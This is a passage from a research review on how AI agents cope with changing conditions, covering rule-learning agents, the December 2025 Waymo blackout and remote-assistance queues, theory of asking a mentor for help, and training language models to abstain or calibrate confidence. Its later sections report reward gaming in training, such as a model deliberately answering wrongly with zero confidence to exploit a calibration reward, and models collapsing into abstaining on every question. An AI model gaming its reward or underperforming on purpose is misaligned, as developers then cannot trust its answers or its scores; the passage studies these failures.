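GLOVE stores individual results. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the agent store general rules instead. Each rule states that a particular action has a particular effect under a particular condition, so an experiment could prove it wrong. The language model itself never changes. Everything the agent learns goes into a separate list of rules, so a person can read what it believes and why.

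In EvoBelief, a new rule begins as a guess, usually after an unexpected result. It can't guide the agent's plans until it has passed independent tests in separate episodes and with different objects. If a later result contradicts the rule, EvoBelief first narrows it to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule stops influencing plans, but EvoBelief keeps it so that new support can restore it. EvoBelief retires a rule only after repeated contradictions leave it without support.

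The researchers tested this in MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms, doors and keys. In each run of 40 episodes, the blue key opened a red door for the first 20 episodes and the green key opened it for the last 20. The red key never worked. Two of the three versions had other odd rules. In one, for example, the agent could lift a box only if its hands were empty and the door was shut.

Using Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes in a final test on new layouts, while the same agent without learned rules solved 1.3%. That comparison makes EvoBelief look unusually good because ordinary expectations were nearly useless in these worlds. In the most normal version, the agent without learned rules solved about half of the episodes, while EvoBelief solved 83% before the key changed and 78% afterwards. Without experiments, EvoBelief did no better than the agent without rules.

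EvoBelief will probably still have trouble with changes that cause no failure. It runs an experiment only when the result could affect a decision and no accepted rule settles the question. Once it accepts a rule that an action is useless, it has no reason to try that action again, even if the action would now work. The experiment with the keys doesn't test this, because the blue key stopped working as soon as the rule changed. Occasionally retesting old rules, as ERRAND does with notes, would help.

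### From test environments to real work

Trying things is unusually safe in all of these experiments. A probe in AdaExploreBench has no penalty, and GLOVE can repeat a move in a game any number of times. A repair shop's agent can't send a payment five times to see whether the bank's rules have changed. When an action isn't safe to repeat, GLOVE can hide the doubtful memory and wait until ordinary work provides new evidence. In Frozen Lake, this delayed recovery from episode 26 to 32 after one change and from 45 to 54 after the other. A real agent could also use a test copy of the system or ask a person.

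Real results are also noisier. In a game where a move always has the same effect, one repetition settles the question. Otherwise, Yin and Du give a number of repetitions that is always enough:

n ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here K is the number of possible results, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and ε is the total error allowed across the estimated probabilities. To measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, K is 2, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.2, which gives 219 repetitions. The formula overestimates the number needed, and a more exact calculation gives about 100, but few agents could repeat a real task even that often. EvoBelief acknowledges that a noisy setting would require statistical tests instead of its simple counts of successes and contradictions.

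In other respects, the tests may be harder than real work. An agent that doubts that a line needs more intervention when it is speeding up is using common sense. Three people who reviewed 40 of the AdaExploreBench episodes rated the reversals 4.1 out of 5 for plausibility on average, compared with 4.6 for the replaced measurements. Real changes usually have a reason that an agent can look up, and often come with an announcement. The simulated applications that Huang and colleagues built are closer to office work, and their finding that agents usually record a new fact once they see it seems the most likely to carry over to real work. The size of GLOVE's gains is less certain, because the main results come from GPT-4o, a much older model.

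Changes are also far more common in these tests than in most jobs. Every episode in the main AdaExploreBench test contains one, so an agent benefits from suspecting one. If a real change came only once in 1,000 attempts, the cumulative-sum test with its alarm set at 4 would give about three false alarms for every real one. An agent in that position should treat an alarm as a reason to check, and keep its notes until it has seen the new rules.

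## Waymo cars ask for help in a power cut

An agent that can't safely test a change for itself can ask a person, but only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were running in San Francisco when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. According to Fortune (2025), that was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Some taxis stopped in front of the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections.

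Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. But a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it should go, and it waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked well in smaller outages. They relied on quick replies, an assumption that was out of date once the fleet had grown and a third of the city lost power.

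### How the requests piled up

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours Waymo saw no notable problems. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

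The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set just before 5 pm that day, so the cars may have been less certain of what they saw, but this is only a guess.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars. The stops also include some caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so not all of them were caused by dark traffic lights. On the same day, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully.

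Poor phone coverage may have made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who partly blamed "local connectivity" for the late confirmations. When the regulator asked about the causes, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests.

### What the stopped cars did to the city

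The disruption looks worse in city records than in Waymo's. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new trips but left the cars on the streets.

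Three incidents affected the fire department. At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for the other crews. This happened well before the surge in requests, so the surge can't explain every problem. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Soon afterwards, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading for a different fire, although the city had sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area.

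The staff shortage also affected the people trying to get the cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June, when five calls totalling 38 minutes got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

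At a conference in January, a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The city can't give a full count because its staff were dealing with the emergency and recorded only some of what happened. It also can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage.

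### When every copy asks at once

An invented example shows how quickly such requests can overwhelm a team. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help every 3 minutes, and each request takes a member of staff 30 seconds. The number of people needed is

800 × 30 / 180 ≈ 133

and they would have to answer without a pause. With fewer people, a queue forms. It doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting doesn't ask again, but a large part of the fleet ends up standing still.

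A team of 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. The 800 cars share these answers, so each car gets one every 5.7 minutes instead of every 3. In those 5.7 minutes, the car drives for 2.5 and stands still for 3.2. The table gives the averages for teams of different sizes.

| Staff answering | Time a car stands still per request | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.5 minutes | 133 |
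| 100 | 1.5 minutes | 300 |
| 70 | 3.2 minutes | 450 |
| 35 | 8.9 minutes | 625 |

On an ordinary day, the same fleet needs far fewer people. If each car asks for help once an hour, about seven people are busy on average. Because the requests come at unrelated times, a team of 15 would almost always be enough. The outage in the example requires a team nine times the normal size, with no time to hire anyone.

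A bigger fleet makes this gap wider. Unrelated requests even out as their number grows, so on an ordinary day about 41 people would give 3,000 cars the same margin of safety that 15 give 800. The company would reasonably count having fewer people per car as greater efficiency. But if all 3,000 cars ask for help every 3 minutes, the company needs 500 people, twelve times its normal team.

Waymo (2026) says in a February post that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. Only some of them would be free to help in any one city. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity.

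The average load in December was probably much lighter than in the example. Even if all 7,000 crossings happened before 5:55 pm and each needed a 30-second check, the checks would have kept only about ten people busy. The backlog must therefore have come from requests arriving in bunches, checks taking longer than 30 seconds, too few staff or bad connections. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike", which a daily average would not have shown.

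The same thing can happen to agents that work only on computers. If a bank changes its payment rules overnight, every ordering agent that pays through it may stop the next morning and ask its owner what to do. The agents are copies of a few models, so they will tend to become uncertain at the same point. When they all have the same question, one person should be able to answer it once for all of them. This works for "Has the power failed in this district?" but not for "Is anyone crossing in front of this car?", which needs a separate answer each time.

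The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Permission to go is useless to a blocked car until the one blocking it moves, so staff who treat each car separately may answer cars that can't move yet.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but stopping moves some of the risk onto other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. The harm grows with time and with the number of cars that stop. One car waiting for half a minute at a quiet crossing is a nuisance, but hundreds of stopped cars after an earthquake could block the routes that people need to escape.

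A simple calculation shows how long a car should wait. Let p be the chance of a serious mistake that a check would prevent, H the harm of that mistake and c the harm done by each minute of waiting. The check is worth making if the wait is shorter than

W = pH / c

Suppose p is 1 in 20,000 and the mistake is as bad as 100,000 minutes of blocking an empty lane. Then pH is 5, and the car should wait up to 5 minutes there. If traffic behind it makes each minute ten times as harmful, the limit falls to 30 seconds. A rule to wait for a reply can therefore be right when replies take 20 seconds but wrong when they take 10 minutes, even though the danger at the crossing is the same.

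The car shouldn't always drive on when the time runs out, because it may be able to pull over. Waiting at the roadside is much less harmful and avoids the risky crossing. A car in the middle of an intersection has nowhere to pull over, so it would be better for the car to ask for help while approaching the lights and pull over if no reply comes in time. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, but by then the streets were full.

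The right default for other agents also depends on what happens while they wait for a reply. Holding back a hospital's urgent order, for example, could do more harm than placing it. Whoever sets up such an agent should decide in advance what it does if nobody replies.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, so it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they ask for help less often. At the March hearing, it apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and begun sorting problems by priority.

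Marking a region where the power is out should help cars judge whether a dark light is really out. A car that sees a dark light has to consider that glare or a truck may be hiding a working one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 lights is out on a normal day, and the car fails to see a working light 1 time in 2,000. The odds that the light is really out are then only about 2 to 1, so asking is reasonable. In a region where 90% of the lights are out, the odds become 18,000 to 1, and the car hardly needs to ask.

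The mark is saved information, so it can go out of date when the power returns. All the cars also depend on it, so if somebody marks the wrong region, the cars there will all be too confident at once. The cars would still need to check each light and the traffic around it.

Later incidents don't test this remedy directly, because they had other causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and taken cars off the road before pausing the service (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). That is an improvement on December, because a smaller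 fleet sends fewer requests for help and blocks fewer streets.

San Francisco wants more than voluntary changes, so SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety issue that the new rules needed to address. The city has the stronger case because its dispatchers had already struggled to reach Waymo in June.

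### The theory of asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) try to prove when asking for help can keep an agent safe. Their agent makes a long series of decisions and can ask a mentor, usually a person, for help at any step. Most theories of learning let the agent try everything and improve from its mistakes, but trial and error isn't acceptable here because a catastrophe is a mistake that nobody can repair.

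The agent's score at each step is the probability that its action avoids catastrophe. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these scores, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent never sees its scores, because in real life people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

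Its loss, which the paper calls regret, is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

R = (μ₁ᵐ × μ₂ᵐ × … × μ_Tᵐ) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)

Here T is the number of steps, μₜ is the agent's score at step t, and μₜᵐ is the score for the mentor's choice in the same situation. The aim is for R to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

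The first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides all possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action. Knowing the correct action in one section gives no information about the others.

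Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 45% of the time. If each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

### Act where it is familiar, ask where it is not

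The positive result needs the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Under that condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that does the following at each step:

1. It keeps a list of possible policies the mentor might be following, and trusts each one less when it disagrees with the mentor's answers. It chooses one of them at random, favouring those it trusts more, and sees what action that policy proposes.
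2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose this same action. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks.
3. It also asks now and then at random, so that it keeps learning in situations that seem familiar.

The first step limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how bad each one is. The second step relies on an assumption called local generalization, that an action the mentor considered safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, applying the mentor's answer for one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, where L is a constant. The paper proves that the total loss approaches zero, as does the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help.

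In that model, the agent's actions can end everything but don't otherwise affect which situations it meets later. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), removes this limit. It illustrates the difficulty with two doors, one to heaven and one to hell, with no way back. An agent can't learn which is which by trying them, and once through a door, it will seem to be doing as well as anyone could there. The paper therefore compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and makes every choice independently.

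The proof starts with a method that learns when it is always given the right answer, and shows that the method still works when it is given the answer only sometimes. Adding the familiarity test then makes the method avoid catastrophe. Finally, the proof shows that any method with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor. An agent that rarely makes an irreversible mistake keeps reaching situations about as good as the mentor's and acts well in them, so its average loss per step approaches zero.

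The guarantee is weak in practice, because the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of decisions. Leaving out constants, it is

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For a million decisions, this gives about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 534,000 if n is 10. A street scene needs far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent data to learn from at the start could cut the number of questions considerably.

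### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed a different kind of caution. Their agent keeps many possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

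Suppose a car assigns 90% probability to a model in which crossing is safe, 7% to one in which it is dangerous, and 3% to others. The first two cover 97%, so the car considers only those. Crossing is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while pulling over is worth 0.6 in both. An ordinary agent would cross, because crossing is better on average. The pessimistic agent would pull over, because the worst case is 0.6 for pulling over and 0.1 for crossing.

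An agent like this might never try anything new, so it can also let the mentor choose. It randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, weighted by their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate is higher than its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor decide.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even one its designers didn't think to forbid. Their approach is attractive for a changing world because the agent doesn't need to meet similar situations again. But one of the agent's models must describe the true world correctly, and the calculation is far too large for a real computer. Plaut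 and colleagues' method needs only a measure of similarity, which is easier to supply but still hard to get right.

### Which assumptions the power cut broke

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a human driver ready to take over. Unlike Waymo's remote staff, that driver has only one car to supervise and is always there.

| What the proofs assume | What happened in San Francisco |
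|---|---|
| The mentor answers before the agent has to act | Replies slowed at about 5 pm |
| Asking is as safe as doing what the mentor would do | Cars blocked roads while they waited |
| One agent has the mentor to itself | Hundreds of cars shared the remote staff |
| The agent sees everything relevant | Cars lacked information about the wider outage |
| The agent can tell which situations are unfamiliar | Some cars asked about lights they could probably have handled |

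The first three did the most damage, and a better algorithm for deciding when to ask would only partly fix them. In the theory, nothing changes while the agent waits for the mentor to reply. A realistic version would have to treat waiting as an action with its own risks, which depend on how long the queue is.

The guarantee also limits only the total number of questions, so an agent allowed 32,000 questions in a million decisions could ask all of them in one afternoon. The agent needs fewer questions over time because each answer covers similar situations later, but when 800 copies ask at the same moment, none of them can benefit from the answers the others receive.

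Waymo's new regional mark addresses the fourth assumption. Two dark crossings can look identical to a car even when one has a single broken light and the other is part of a citywide outage. Adding the outage to the car's description of its situation distinguishes the two, and makes the second similar to thousands of other crossings that went well.

Pessimism wouldn't have solved the problem either, because an agent that hands over difficult decisions still needs somebody to make them. The guarantee against causing a new kind of disaster also covers only what one agent does. A single car waiting at a light was nothing new, and the trouble came from hundreds of cars waiting at once.

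### Do language-model agents ask?

Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than the staff could handle, but language-model agents tend to ask too little. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Each agent received a short request and a set of records that were incomplete or out of date, while an operator knew several other facts about that day.

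In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has to return early, but this doesn't change the best plan. Such pairs test whether agents ask only about facts that affect the plan or about everything that sounds important.

They measured the value of each fact with a solver, a program that finds the best plan exactly. The solver finds the plan that would do least badly whether or not the fact holds, and calculates how much that plan could still lose. If one plan is best in both cases, asking about the fact has no value. In a task about blending candy, for example, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it can't improve the plan.

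When the models had every fact from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for facts. They discovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't, so they were only slightly better at finding the ones that mattered.

The test is somewhat harder than ordinary work because the operator answers only questions about a specific thing. "Any other constraints?" would be a sensible question to a colleague, but the operator won't answer it. The agents did know, though, that their first plan would count and that they should ask questions before making it.

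The operator in these tests was a language model that the researchers had adjusted to reply like real people. In 79 earlier sessions with 19 participants, people who had just seen a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies. An unadjusted simulated operator left it out in 7%. The theory's mentor is therefore unrealistic even when nobody is overworked, because people don't always think to give an answer they know. An agent may have to ask a second time.

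Programming agents have similar trouble. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred essential details in 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had full information and 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were unrelated to any gap.

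At the start of a task, the agents could rarely tell what information was missing. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent therefore has to keep looking for gaps as it works, because it would miss most of them if it asked all its questions first.

More recent models still rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who don't state all their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already told them.

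## Training models to search or hold back

Language-model agents seldom ask questions, and they often answer from memory when they should search or admit that they don't know. This is partly because of how developers score them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined popular tests of language models and found that the vast majority mark each answer as either right or wrong. "I don't know" counts as wrong, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, which favours models that guess.

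On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

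### What an answer and a search are worth

Penalising errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer is worth on average

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, a guess with probability p of being correct has a positive expected score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about a lift's weight limit.

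The same rule shows when to search. With k = 3, an answer at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. If a search raises accuracy to 97%, the expected score rises to 0.97 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.88, a gain of 0.68 points before any deduction for the search itself. If the score counted only right answers, the gain would be 0.17, so the penalty for errors makes the search four times as valuable.

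The rule works only if the model's confidence accounts for the age of its knowledge. Suppose a model is 95% confident that it learned a fact correctly, but there is a 14% chance that the fact has changed since. Its chance of being right is about 0.95 × 0.86, or 82%. If the model ignores the possible change, it will value its answer at 0.80 and estimate that a search adds only 0.08. Accounting for the change lowers the answer's value to 0.27 and raises the gain from searching to 0.61.

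### Training a model to abstain on questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to show this kind of restraint using TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that were true only for a certain period. Each question comes with a long document, and some have no right answer. For example, when asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. The right reply was "No Answer", because she had divorced in 1965 and married Fabre in 1968. The easy questions give explicit dates, and the hard ones use vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s".

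The training had two stages. First, OpenAI's o1 wrote step-by-step solutions, the researchers kept those that reached the right answer (2,119 easy and 1,045 hard), and a small model learned to imitate them. Second, the small model went through reinforcement learning, where it attempted questions many times and training made its higher-scoring replies more likely. A right answer earned up to 2 points and a correct "No Answer" earned 1. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one earned nothing. The model also got half a point for using the right format.

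The table shows how often replies exactly matched the right answer, including "No Answer". Every model had the document.

| Model and method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt only | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain fine-tuning | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked solutions and reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini, prompt only | 44.1% | 37.1% |

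A model with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o, which is a large gain, though the comparison slightly favors the smaller model. GPT-4o scored 45.2% on the easy questions when it received only the sentences about the relevant period. Plain fine-tuning also did better than its exact-match score suggests. Few of its answers matched the correct ones exactly, but they shared more words with them than before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning failed without the worked solutions.

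### Abstaining too little or on everything

Despite its high accuracy, the trained model was unreliable at abstaining. The easy test had 2,866 questions, of which 322 were unanswerable. The model abstained on only 38% of the unanswerable questions and 9% of the answerable ones, so it could partly tell them apart, but about two-thirds of its abstentions were mistakes. On the hard questions, reinforcement learning made it abstain less and answer many more unanswerable questions.

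Zhou and colleagues suggest that abstaining correctly on these questions is harder than speculating. The reward probably contributed too, because a right answer earned up to twice as much as a correct abstention and a wrong answer carried no penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points and a correct abstention earns 1. If a question has a 40% chance of being unanswerable and the model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.5 points on average and abstaining earns 0.4.

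Changing the prompt or the training method mostly raised or lowered correct and mistaken abstentions together. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt increased both, and plain fine-tuning reduced both.

The mix of questions mattered even more. In the original training set, 12.4% of the easy questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised this to 50%, the model answered "No Answer" to all 2,866 test questions. With that mix, always abstaining earns 0.5 points per question. Always answering earns as much only if the model averages 1 of the 2 available points on answerable questions. The fully trained model averaged about that, so a model that is still learning earns more by always abstaining.

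Search agents can collapse in the same way. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. When it started without worked examples, the agent learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions. The researchers then made the reward for abstaining smaller on questions the agent could usually answer, and adjusted it during training whenever the agent abstained too often or too rarely. When the agent started with worked examples, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 28% of all questions, while right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

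Whether that is the best balance depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which a developer has to judge before choosing a training method. With k = 3, the improved agent still scores −0.31 per question, which is worse than never answering. An agent with the same preparation and a fixed reward of 0.8 for abstaining answers fewer questions correctly (42.6%) but scores slightly above zero, because it declines 44% of the questions.

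### Whether the skill carried over

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on TimeQA helped with other kinds of questions. One test used 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, including questions that can't be answered from the passage. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
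|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after plain fine-tuning | 69% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that abstention is hard to carry over to new subjects. This is clearly true of the small model, which almost stopped abstaining after reinforcement learning. In one case it named the Netherlands as the country that no longer uses a certain pharmacy symbol, although according to the passage the symbol was common there.

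But the larger model carried over a useful part of the skill after plain fine-tuning, the method that had looked worst on TimeQA. It did less well on two multiple-choice tests, where it recognised fewer than one in five of the unanswerable questions. The paper doesn't report reinforcement learning on the larger model, so it is unclear whether the model's size or the training method made the difference.

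### When searching does not help

An agent that isn't sure can search instead of abstaining, but searching has its own problems. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, with and without a search tool. Half the questions were unanswerable because they were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

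Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Resource use per correct reply, measured as the text the model read and wrote plus a fixed amount for each search, doubled. When o4-mini was allowed to search more, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse.

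Search results seem to encourage models to answer because people mostly write about what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the evidence indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer.

The researchers tried four remedies on six of the models, all without training.

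| Remedy | Right answers | Correct abstentions | Cost per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents saying that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The first three are good value for a change of prompt, though models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

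These results don't contradict the finding that models search too little when a request doesn't mention a change. An agent can waste searches on the 2030 World Cup and still not check whether Tony Hoare is alive. Rewarding it for searching less would help with the wasted searches but could make it skip more of the checks it needs.

The test also hardly covers outdated knowledge. When Xie and colleagues replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.3 points. Few of the answers can have changed in those seven years, so training on such questions would do little to teach a model that some facts go out of date.

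### Training confidence without losing accuracy

A model could also state how confident it is, and leave the software or the user to decide whether that is enough. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a small change in the reward decides whether this works. Suppose a model states a confidence c between 0 and 1 and earns

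right answer: 1 − m(1 − c)²

wrong answer: −mc²

where m sets how much calibration counts. The model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, p. Its average reward is then p − mp(1 − p).

With m = 1, this equals p², which is always positive and rises with p, so the model gains by trying its best. With m = 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average by answering honestly. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated.

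This happened in practice. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about a set of sources, two of which the researchers had removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Confidence included, m = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Confidence included, m = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With m = 2, the model gave up mainly on the harder questions, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With m = 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of ordinary training on all four question sets. On the set where the paper plots confidence against accuracy, the m = 1 model was well calibrated, while the model trained only for right answers was overconfident.

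So calibration can improve with almost no loss of accuracy, at least in small models. But every question had a fixed answer, and a model that is perfectly calibrated on such questions can still be overconfident about facts that change, such as who is mayor of Paris.

### Training on answers that were true at the cutoff

Most training for abstention doesn't distinguish facts that may change from facts that won't. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to ask a model questions with known answers, keep the ones it gets right, and replace the answer to each of the others with "I don't know". The paper's method improves on this by discarding borderline cases, such as lucky guesses. But if the answer key is as old as the model's knowledge, a fact the model learned correctly is labeled "known", and training teaches the model to state it with confidence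 even if it may change next year.

Methods that don't rely on an answer key can have the same problem. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) has a model answer each question ten times and rewards it for saying "sure" when an answer agrees with at least half of the ten. When asked who the mayor is, a model that learned a former mayor's name well will give that name all ten times and be rewarded for saying "sure", because agreement measures how firmly the model holds a belief and not whether the belief is still true.

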